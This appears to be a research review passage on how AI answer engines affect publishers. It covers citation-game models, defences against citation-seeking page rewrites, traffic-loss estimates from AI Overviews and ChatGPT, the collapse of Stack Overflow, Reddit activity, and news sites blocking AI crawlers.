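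| Citation rule | Answer uses every document | Answer uses only the documents closest to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Some games have no stable outcome | Some games have no stable outcome |
| Softmax | Edits can cycle forever if β is high | Edits can cycle forever if β is high |
| Linear | Edits always stop | Edits can cycle forever |

A small example with two publishers shows why winner-takes-all is unstable. Advice about descaling lies on a line from 0 (use vinegar) to 1 (use citric acid). Publisher A's original page is at 0 and B's is at 1. The language model's own answer would be that either works, so z = 0.5. In this example, α = 0.5 and λ = 2.25. Both pages affect the answer equally, so the page closer to z is always closer to the answer.

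Under winner-takes-all, A and B start with half the citations each. A moves to 0.01 and takes them all, with a penalty of about 0.0002. B responds by moving to 0.98, and the two keep moving inwards until one of them, say A, reaches 0.5. B can then only match A, which would earn it half the citations but carry a penalty of 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56, so B goes back to its original page, where the penalty is zero. A no longer needs to be in the middle, so it moves back to 0.01, and the cycle repeats.

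If λ is below 2, the cost of joining A is less than the value of half the citations. Both publishers then stay at 0.5 and each gets half the citations, the same share as before they edited anything. After incurring editing costs, they give identical advice, which matches what the language model would have generated anyway. Rewriting tools that lower the labour cost of editing could therefore end the race by removing the disagreement between publishers.

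The linear rule is gentler. At its steepest setting, each publisher's best position doesn't depend on the other's. With λ = 2.25, each moves a tenth of the way towards z, so the pages settle at 0.05 and 0.95. With λ = 0.5, each moves a third of the way. The pull towards z weakens as α rises. At α = 1, the two pages are always equally far from the answer, so neither publisher has a reason to edit.

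To prove that edits stop under the linear rule when the answer uses every document, Dekel and colleagues construct one score for all the publishers. Whenever a publisher gains from an edit, the score rises by the same amount. The score has an upper limit, so edits that each gain at least a minimum amount must eventually stop. It rises as documents move towards z, towards their originals and, with three or more publishers, towards one another, so the linear rule also gives publishers reasons to make their documents more alike.

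The guarantee fails if the answer uses only some of the documents, because a publisher whose page is left out can still compete for citations but can't affect the answer. In Dekel and colleagues' example of an endless cycle, the answer always uses the same two of three documents. The publishers of those two gain by editing them to move the answer away from the third document, and the third publisher then edits its document to move closer to the answer. Using only some documents is the more realistic case, since an engine searching the web retrieves only a small fraction of the available pages.

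### Stable but not better

Dekel and colleagues also simulated five publishers, with 500 runs for each setting. When the answer used every document, the softmax and linear rules always led to a stable outcome, and winner-takes-all almost never did. When it used fewer documents, even the softmax and linear rules sometimes failed to reach one. The softmax result is less reassuring because the main simulations set β to 1, which gives publishers only a weak incentive to edit. With two publishers at that setting, a page that matched the answer perfectly would get only 73% of the citations, even if its rival were as far from the answer as possible.

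Yet winner-takes-all usually served users better. Its citations were closer to the answer, and its answers were closer to the question, except that answers drawn entirely from publishers' documents were less relevant. Publishers did worst under this rule because competition forced them to make large edits. The best rule therefore depends on how much weight the engine's designer gives to publishers.

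The model measures users' welfare only by relevance, without counting accuracy or whether users are shown that sources disagree. In the two-publisher example, identical pages at 0.5 would get a perfect score for the relevance of citations. The simulations are good evidence that instability and relevance can occur together, but they don't show that users end up better informed.

### Rewarding facts as well as penalising tricks

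Dekel and colleagues' model treats all movement towards the answer alike, whether a publisher adds a useful fact or an empty boast. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, ask how an engine could distinguish the two kinds of edit. In their repeated game, a publisher sees the engine's current defence and rewrites its pages to win citations. The engine compares the pages before and after the rewrite, then updates its defence.

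Penalties alone tend to have limited effect. Headings and prominent figures, for instance, can be signs of a clear page or one written to attract citations. The more strongly such features correlate with quality, the more a penalty on them hurts good pages, and the weaker the engine's best penalty becomes. Above a certain correlation, the best penalty in the model is zero. Penalties also give publishers no profitable way to improve a page.

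Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for checkable facts. A language model counts the claims, numbers and named sources that the original page supports and the rewrite makes more prominent. In their earbuds example, the battery life, sweat resistance and weight earn credit, but "expert-recommended" does not. The engine subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score and places pages with lower scores earlier in the material it gives the model that writes the answer.

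Each defence's score is the sum of two percentages: the share of the visibility gained through rewriting that the defence removes, and the final change in visibility from its level before any rewriting. Across three sets of test questions and three answer engines, the new method beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points. But the score can be positive only if rewriting raised visibility before the defence acted. On the shopping questions with the main engine, the published percentages imply that rewriting raised visibility by about 19% under the new method and hardly at all under the others. The other defences therefore scored low partly because the rewrites achieved little.

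A language model also rated quality directly, and these ratings are easier to interpret. On the shopping questions, rewritten pages averaged 0.760 under the reward scheme and 0.741 when the engine rejected suspicious pages outright. The answers scored 0.520 under the reward scheme and 0.515 under outright rejection. Both differences favour the reward scheme but are small.

The scheme still worked better than a simple warning when publishers knew its rule and wrote to exploit it. It was much weaker when the engine accepted outside evidence, because a publisher could create a second page to support its invented claims. Checking only against the original page closes that loophole, but the scheme then encourages publishers to present existing facts clearly and gives no credit for new information. For example, someone who tests six descalers and adds the results to an old guide would get no credit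 for them. A new page also has no earlier version to check against.

### From ranked lists to composed answers

Dekel and colleagues' model includes a ranked list as the special case in which α is 0 and z is the question itself. Publishers then compete to be close to a fixed target, as they do in ordinary search. When the engine composes an answer, each edit can move the target. Because of this difference, the linear rule, which is known to guarantee stability for ranked lists, guarantees it for answers only if the engine uses every document.

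Specialisation may not carry over either. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, niches survive because different people see different content. Dekel and colleagues model one question at a time, with one answer for everybody, so publishers have no separate audiences to serve. Real publishers face thousands of questions, and query fan-out splits each into several searches, which could create niches that the model leaves out. Nobody has yet combined the two models to test this.

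Both kinds of model give authors unrealistic control by letting them place a page anywhere in the space. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that creators can change their words but often don't know how the system will represent those words. Laboratory tests of real page edits are a better guide to what authors can achieve. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that research on recommenders rarely uses such models to monitor real systems, and that models of viewers have mostly developed separately from models of creators.

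The citation game also leaves out the loss of visits that drives Peyronnet's model. In the game, a publisher with half the citations receives the same payoff whether those citations bring a thousand readers or ten, and no publisher ever stops publishing.

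## Experiments and traffic records: how many visits answer engines take away

Peyronnet's model depends on how much of a page's value an engine keeps, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers have measured a narrower quantity, the drop in how often people click through to websites when an AI answer is available. Their estimates of this drop range from about 5% to about 40%, largely because the researchers count different things.

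### Hiding AI Overviews at random

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the first randomised experiment on this question. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and 1,065 of them kept a browser extension installed for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview before they saw it and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. In a survey afterwards, over 95% of the people outside the AI Mode group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

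Google tried to show an Overview on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks per search on unpaid links to other sites, while people who didn't see it made 0.62, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% in their revised results, compared with 38% in their April draft. The share of searches that ended with no click rose from 54% to 73%. Where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the Overviews caused the difference. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups.

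More than half of these searches ended without a click even when the Overview was hidden, so high totals of "zero-click" searches are a poor measure of how many visits AI takes away. For example, UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a figure from the research firm SparkToro that up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a visit to a public website in early 2026.

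The loss came almost entirely from searches where the Overview sat above every other result, which was its usual position. When it appeared lower down, people clicked just as often with it as without it. Google chooses the position, so the two groups of searches may also differ in other ways. When the extension deleted an Overview, it also moved the first link to the top of the page. Some of the lost clicks may therefore be due to links being further down, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

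Clicks on links inside the Overview replaced few of the lost clicks. Radsch puts them at about 7% of outbound clicks on these searches, which works out to two or three clicks per hundred searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of a panel of web users, found that users clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

Across all searches, people in the AI Mode group clicked even less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. Each AI Mode conversation counted as one search however many questions it contained, so the gap per question is probably wider. But many people in this group dropped out or installed software to get ordinary results back, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory.

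### Fewer clicks, or better ones?

Google disputes that its AI features are taking large numbers of visits away from websites. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that click volumes were "relatively stable" and that reports of decline rested on "flawed methodologies". She has also argued that AI Overviews send higher-quality clicks, from visitors who are more interested in buying and spend more time on the site.

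By three measures, the visits lost to Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were as good as the ones that remained. They checked how often visitors returned to Google with the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of the three differed between people who saw Overviews and people who didn't. The argument about quality plausibly predicts longer visits on average, because an Overview could satisfy people who want a single fact and would have left the site within seconds, while people with a real interest still click. The experiment didn't track purchases or subscriptions, so it didn't test Google's point about buyers.

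Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. In the experiment, people with Overviews made about 98 searches each and people without them about 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too rough to rule out an effect of a fifth. Total clicks are more informative. Over the two weeks, hiding Overviews added about 7.6 clicks per person on the searches where Google would have shown one, so any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks. Google's own totals might still have held steady for other reasons, but Radsch notes that the company gave no evidence for them.

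Users also reported no benefit. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and gave similar ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. People who stayed in the AI Mode group were more than a point less satisfied. However, participants were rating Google as a whole, and Overviews appeared on only two-fifths of searches. The survey also did not test whether people had found the right answer, or how quickly.

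### Wikipedia in three languages

Google turned on AI Overviews for American users in May 2024, but not for users in Germany or France that year. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use this difference to estimate the effect on Wikipedia's traffic. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, then compared the five months before the launch with the eight months from May to December.

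The method is difference-in-differences, and the result can be reproduced from the published averages. In the German comparison, monthly search visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, which is 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell to 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so the English articles lost about 5.45% relative to the German ones. The same calculation with French gives 4.82%. Attributing the whole English fall of about 16% to Overviews would make their effect look about three times as large.

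An earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 15%. That figure still circulates widely, but the October 2026 version supersedes it.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much their result depends on the assumption that the languages would otherwise have followed the same trend. The loss remains statistically significant if the languages drifted apart after May by up to 40% of the largest earlier drift in the comparison with German, or 35% in the comparison with French. A drift as large as the earlier one would therefore put the result in doubt. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. Comparing with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%, but this covers only the months before Overviews reached Japan in August 2024, and the Japanese edition has a very different audience. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

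Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that, for a site this large, a 5% drop means about 100 million fewer visits a month. This figure includes only the page on which a reader arrives, not any further articles the reader would have opened from there.

### When people ask a chatbot instead

A chatbot can also take visits away from websites when people use it instead of a search engine. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied this with records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was opening ChatGPT's web search to more users.

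Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap was almost as wide after they adjusted for differences between households and weeks. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many questions, and some sessions are for tasks such as rewriting an email, which would never have led to a visit. They couldn't see what people typed, so they used the other sites a household was visiting at the time as a rough guide to the task. Accounting for the task in this way hardly changed the gap.

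The gap between ChatGPT and Google is smaller when measured by the number of visits. The published totals work out to 0.41 visits per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google query. If those totals are comparable, most ChatGPT sessions lead to no visits and a few lead to many sites. Ad-funded sites' share of referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller from ChatGPT than from Google, while reference sites' share was 13.1 points larger.

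Households that started using ChatGPT made more conventional searches at first, perhaps because a new job or project gave them more to look up. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were searching about 39% less than before. Since people choose when to start, other changes in their lives could explain part of this fall.

OpenAI provided a cleaner test on February 5, 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without signing in with 429 that used Google's Gemini chatbot. They detected no overall fall in conventional searches. The estimated change was zero, plus or minus nearly four searches a week.

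Households that had searched less than the median did cut their searches, by 3.7 a week or about 36%. But their use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session every nine weeks. For wider access to have caused the whole fall, each extra session would have had to replace more than thirty searches, unless web access also made their existing sessions much better substitutes for Google. The evidence that it caused the whole fall is therefore weak.

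These records end in July 2025, and ChatGPT has grown a great deal since. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search.

Smaller sites may be losing the most. Padilla, Lam, Lambrecht and Hollenbeck followed 2,041 people who began using chatbots in the tools' first year, and compared them with people who hadn't started yet. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the chatbot users' searches barely changed for about 20 weeks and then fell by 21.7%. They kept using search engines to reach sites they already knew, but used them far less to ask questions.

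Padilla and co-authors also ranked websites by traffic and divided them into four groups, each with a quarter of the total traffic. The top group contained seven sites, and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Chatbot users' requests to sites in the bottom group fell by 41.8%, but their traffic to the 500 largest sites showed no significant decline. Few readers of a small kettle-care site would have been regular chatbot users in 2023, so the site didn't necessarily lose 41.8% of its visitors. It has become more exposed to such losses as more people have started using chatbots regularly.

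### Why the percentages differ

| Source | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Unpaid clicks per search, where an Overview appeared | Down 39.8% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Unpaid clicks per person, all Google searches | Down about 13% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All search visits to English Wikipedia | Down 5.45% or 4.82% |
| Shi and colleagues | Searches 20 to 30 weeks after taking up ChatGPT | Down about 39% |
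| UCLA Anderson Review, on Padilla and co-authors | Searches by early chatbot users | Down 21.7% |

The second row is a calculation from Agarwal and Sen's April draft. People who saw Overviews made about 51 clicks on outside sites over two weeks, and hiding the Overviews added 7.6, so Overviews removed about 13% of the clicks that Google would otherwise have sent. The gap in clicks per search is larger, at 19%, partly because the group without Overviews made slightly fewer searches. Either figure is a better estimate of what websites lose overall than 39.8%, since Overviews don't appear on most searches.

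Exposure to Overviews was even lower in the Wikipedia data, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole 5.45% loss came from American readers, they made about 14% fewer visits from search, which is close to the experiment's 13%. The match is partly luck, because Google was still changing how often Overviews appeared and brought them to other countries during 2024, so the true figure for American readers is probably lower.

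The experiment and the Wikipedia records also cover different people. Agarwal and Sen's participants agreed to install tracking software for money and had to be active Google users on a desktop computer. The experiment therefore left out searches on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen. Wikipedia's records include every device and nearly every kind of reader, but they cover only one website, which many people visit for more than a quick fact.

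Marketing firms report larger falls. PPC Land cites an Ahrefs estimate that Overviews cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 58%. It also cites a Seer Interactive estimate that, on queries with an Overview, the share of searches leading to an unpaid click fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. But Seer also found a 41% fall on queries without an Overview, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If the two Seer figures cover the same period, the share for queries with an Overview fell by about 34% relative to the share for other queries, not far from the experimental result. It is unclear why clicks also fell on queries without an Overview.

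### What happened with Google News

Publishers had a similar dispute with Google over Google News, which collects links to articles from many outlets. Most of the evidence suggests that Google News brought publishers readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found that other publishers lost traffic when Google News removed articles from the Associated Press. Calzada and Gil (2020) and Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) found that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain.

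The short description under a search result can bring a publisher traffic. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) describes a 2019 Google experiment, cited by Britain's competition regulator, in which traffic to news publishers fell by 45% when Google showed their results in a form much like a listing without its description. Removing an AI Overview, by contrast, raises clicks by about two-thirds.

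The likely reason is that a headline and a line of text help people choose a page without answering their question. The Google News studies are therefore a poor guide to AI Overviews that replace a page, but they may be a better guide to Overviews that help readers discover one, as with Reddit.

### Publishers' own figures

Publishers know how many visits they receive, but not how many they would have received without AI answers. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, told investors that unpaid referrals from Google fell by about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling about 23% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Together, the two falls would leave it with about half the referrals it had two years before. There is no unaffected group for comparison, so these figures also include any losses from changes in Google's rankings, from people using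 ChatGPT instead of Google, and from readers losing interest.

Ziff Davis also said that its content had appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the number of clicks it received from Google Search. A single answer can display several sources, and most people who saw the company's name there would never have visited its site, so the ratio doesn't measure how many readers the company lost.

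The largest reported drops are usually worst cases. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body, gives a better idea of the typical publisher. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the median member's Google referrals were down 10% from the year before (cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

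Shares of traffic can mislead too. Google search fell from 54% to 24% of traffic at People Inc., the owner of Allrecipes and Investopedia, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. If the company's traffic from other sources had stayed constant, its visits from Google would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. But the share could also have fallen because the company gained readers from other sources.

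Some publishers report little damage. Southern (2026) reports in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* that the newspaper said in September 2026 its audience hadn't dropped since AI Overviews launched in France that July. That covers only seven weeks, and Le Monde has subscribers and app users who don't need Google to find it. The Swiss newspaper Le Temps has a longer record, since Overviews reached Switzerland in March 2025. Its head of audience told De Marchi (2026), in *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)*, that the click rate on news searches had fallen by 40% while the paper's total audience was stable. News sites are also less exposed than recipe or product-advice sites, because Overviews are comparatively rare on news searches.

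Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, compared seven French news sites with six British ones, using traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. The French sites showed no distinct drop when Overviews launched, although traffic to news sites was falling generally. With only thirteen sites and less than three months of data, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a fall in a publisher's traffic is weak evidence that Overviews caused it.

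Companies also have reasons to emphasise some numbers over others. Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI over copyright, and USA TODAY Co. is suing Google for $901 million. USA TODAY Co.'s monthly visitors fell from 187 million to 161 million in a year. Publicly traded publishers also want to reassure investors that they can manage without search.

Figures from the software firm Piano showed publishers' revenue falling less than their search traffic, and company accounts suggest why. According to PPC Land, about 35% of Ziff Davis's revenue in August 2025 came from advertising on its own sites, and about 40% of that depended on search. Search visits therefore supported roughly 14% of revenue, and a 37% fall in those visits would reduce revenue by about 5% if advertising fell in proportion. People Inc. recorded 26% fewer visits to its main sites in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which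 it blamed mainly on AI search. Rijo (2026) reports in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* that the company's digital revenue still rose by 2%, because a 49% increase in licensing income outweighed an 8% fall in digital advertising.

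## What contributors and publishers did after the answers moved

A site that loses readers can keep its writers, at least for a while. How much the loss of readers changes what people write seems to depend on the kind of site. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, has almost emptied, but Reddit's advice forums have not. Large news publishers have mostly tried to control who copies their pages.

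### Stack Overflow empties

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, and found that activity fell by 25% within six months. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), put the fall at 15.6%. As Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, a comparison with other websites can't separate ChatGPT from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. Later events have made the exact figure less important. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

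| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT, which many programmers blame on questions being closed as duplicates and a harsh tone towards beginners. Monthly questions fell by about 7% a year between the peak and November 2022, and have fallen by about 70% a year since. At the earlier rate, users would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The counts exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably a little steeper.

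Lost search visits are probably the smaller part of the explanation. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that, in the site's annual survey, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. A programmer who pastes an error message into a coding assistant doesn't visit Stack Overflow or post a question there. In Peyronnet's model, visits pay for new pages, but each Stack Overflow page starts with a user's question, so the site gets fewer new pages when users take their questions to AI tools.

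Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community replied that predictions of its demise confuse "a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). This fairly describes the archive, which is still online, but it is less convincing about new problems. KIberblick notes that an assistant's solution stays in one person's chat history, where other people can't find it or add that it stopped working in a later version.

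### Were the lost questions repeats?

The public has lost little if Stack Overflow had already answered most of the questions that people stopped posting. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sampled 54,600 questions about Python programming, posted between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after it. A language model graded each question as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the researchers checked its grading against questions that four people had graded identically. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before the release to about 7% by the end of the period, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex. This is the pattern expected under Gans's model, in which AI answers the easy questions and people get the hard ones.

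But these are shares of a shrinking total, and people now ask fewer advanced questions in public too, though the decline has been slower than for basic ones. If the whole site had the same mix as the Python questions, basic questions fell from about 36,500 a month in November 2022 to about 280 in December 2025, and advanced questions fell from about 16,400 to about 2,200, a drop of 86%. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall decline, to 80% below the earlier trend across 30 programming languages. Even on that estimate, advanced questions would be down by more than a quarter.

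Han and colleagues also looked at how well Stack Overflow had covered each subject before ChatGPT, since early language models learned programming partly from the site. Questions about popular languages fell faster than questions about obscure ones, which fits the idea that people stopped asking questions AI could already answer. There is weaker support for the further claim that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in well-covered subjects. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points in well-covered subjects and by 0.11 points in poorly covered ones. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same, and the poorly covered group accounts for only about 0.2% of the subject tags that users attach to questions, so almost any change there would be hard to detect.

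Votes give another clue. If only worthless questions had left, the remaining posts should have earned more votes on average. The 2023 version of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' work found no significant change, which suggests that ordinary useful questions were leaving along with the poor ones. (Voters may have been leaving too, which would blur the comparison.)

None of these measures counts repeated questions directly. A beginner's question about a new release of a popular Python library, for example, is easy and falls in a well-covered subject, but nobody has answered it before. The decline is so large that it could consist entirely of repeats only if more than 99% of the questions posted in November 2022 were repeats, which is hard to believe. Some of the new material may now appear in the forums of individual software projects, which these counts don't include.

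Gans's optimistic result also depends on people who can answer the harder questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of questions with an accepted answer, one the asker had marked as solving the problem, fell by 26% after ChatGPT's release, from 212,775 to 157,187. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports that expert contributors are leaving as well.

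Language models may have written some of the remaining answers. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the model came out, and many of its sister sites on the Stack Exchange network announced similar rules. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, searched 3.8 million answers on 170 of the network's sites for 56 words that language models overuse. By 2024, use of these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu ran the same test on 1,000 lists of ordinary words, and the largest rise among them was about 7%. Use of the AI-favoured words rose by about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but didn't rise on the most edited third. Contributors to the heavily edited sites may use AI less, or they may edit out the telltale words.

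### Reddit's advice forums

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but found no comparable fall in Reddit's developer communities. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger "social fabric". People go there for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot's answer doesn't replace.

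Other researchers reached different conclusions about Reddit. One estimate was an 8.3% fall in posts to advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki suspected the comparisons were at fault, because most studies compared communities with their own past. They compared 26 communities that share practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities of similar size, such as r/knitting, over the same months. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error excludes any fall larger than 3.4%.

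They then repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. This showed that curiosity communities such as r/explainlikeimfive had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. The 18.3% fall in their posts relative to the hobby group after ChatGPT arrived is therefore weak evidence that people were asking a machine instead.

The same exercise suggests that the 3.4% limit is too tight. At the earlier dates, the method produced changes in the advice communities ranging from a 12% fall to a 10% rise, all from ordinary drift. The method could therefore have missed a modest decline, but probably not one as large as Stack Overflow's 25%.

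Steady totals could also hide a fall in human writing if AI-written text replaced it. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts to check for this. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts grew by two or three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, too little to hide an 8.3% fall on their central estimate. They found no sign that AI-written comments also rose more in advice communities, but this result is weaker because neither detector could reliably recognise comments written by two of the four language models they tested.

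### Facts, experiences and Google's summaries

Chatbots rarely sent anyone to Reddit in those early months, but AI Overviews can link to Reddit threads. Zhang and colleagues estimated the 12.0% rise in comments by comparing other communities with sexually explicit ones. They followed 105,012 communities, about a third of them sexually explicit, from January 2024 to July 2025. They dated the start of the effect to August 15, 2024, when Google extended Overviews from the United States to six more countries.

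After that date, the average general-interest community received 12.6 more comments a day than the comparison predicted, against an earlier average of 105. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the gain came from new participants rather than from regulars writing more. Small communities had the largest percentage gains, with comments rising 56% in the second-smallest quarter by subscribers and 10% in the largest quarter. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in new posts, so readers who arrived through a summary apparently joined existing discussions and started few of their own.

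Experience-based communities gained more comments than fact-based ones. Economists distinguish search goods, which a buyer can judge before consuming them, from experience goods, which a buyer has to try. Zhang and colleagues treat their question about the capital of France as a search good and the one about life in Paris as an experience good. They had Google's Gemini model classify a community as fact-based if a user could get most of its value from the posts alone, without comments or interaction, and as experience-based otherwise. Fact-based communities gained 7.7 comments a day and experience-based ones gained 17.6.

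Part of that gap may arise because the study sorts communities by how much comments matter and then measures comments. Extra visitors would leave more comments where discussion is the main attraction. The figures are also counts, so the ratio would be smaller in percentage terms if experience-based communities were busier to begin with. But fact-based communities gained too, so on Reddit discovery outweighed replacement even where a summary should have been a good substitute.

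Then Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, which let users ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The extra gain for experience-based communities fell from 9.5 comments a day to slightly below zero, and their extra gain in commenters fell by 59%. By November 2025, the overall difference from the adult communities was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If AI Mode was responsible, it ended the boost that Overviews gave Reddit after about a year.

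### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

Google keeps adult communities out of its summaries. These communities run on the same platform as the others and share almost no users with them, so people moving between the two groups are unlikely to distort the result. But the adult communities are smaller, and many exist to share pictures and video and have little discussion.

More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a fall in comments in the adult communities. Their average fell from 32.3 to 28.8 comments a day, while the general-interest average rose from 105.4 to 114.5. Adding the two changes gives the estimated gain of 12.6 comments a day. Comparing percentages would instead give a gain of about 22%, because the adult communities' loss is large relative to their size. Nobody knows whether the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same number of comments or at the same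 rate, so it isn't clear which estimate is right.

Zhang and colleagues consider whether American age-verification laws drove the adult decline. They argue that the laws don't cover Reddit, and that people shut out of pornography sites may have moved to it. They also found no significant difference in the earlier trends for comments, but that test is imprecise. A drift at the upper end of its margin of error would by itself produce about 7 of the 12.6 extra comments. Ibrahim and Zaki also found that Reddit's emotional-support communities gained about 11% a year on hobby communities before ChatGPT existed, so a 12% gap between two kinds of community can easily arise without an outside cause.

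Zhang and colleagues' starting date of August 2024 poses a more specific problem, because Google also changed its ranking system that month, as Zhao and Berman (2026) note in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*. If that update moved ordinary Reddit threads up the results page, the extra readers would be wrongly counted as an effect of Overviews. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier update, from March 2024, and found no effect on comments, but that test doesn't cover the August update. Using the American launch in May as the starting date instead gives a gain of 10.1%, which slightly reduces the concern, although most of the months after May also follow the August update.

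The later reversal is harder to attribute to other causes. The gap held steady from April to July 2025 and narrowed only after AI Mode's release. British age checks, which reached Reddit in late July, should have widened the gap by making the adult communities quieter. The Reddit evidence is good reason to doubt that AI summaries always discourage contributors, but the size of the gain is far too uncertain to state as precisely as 12.0%.

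### Wikipedia's editors

The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. Han and colleagues cite research in which growth in views and edits stalled, especially for material that AI could readily supply. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues reported effects on contributions that Ibrahim and Zaki describe as "bounded". A weak result is about what one would expect so far. The editors affected by China's block lost much of their audience overnight, whereas AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%. If editing fell in the same proportion, the change would be easy to miss. Any loss of readers who would have become editors would happen more slowly and wouldn't show up in the first year or two.

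### Publishers close the door to crawlers

Many news publishers responded by blocking AI companies' crawlers. Zhao and Berman used archived robots.txt files to track 30 large news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and Reuters. Twenty-four blocked at least one AI crawler, mostly from mid-2023 onwards and usually starting with OpenAI's. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the 100 largest retailers. Zhao and Berman also cite a 2024 audit by Fletcher, which found that about 48% of widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

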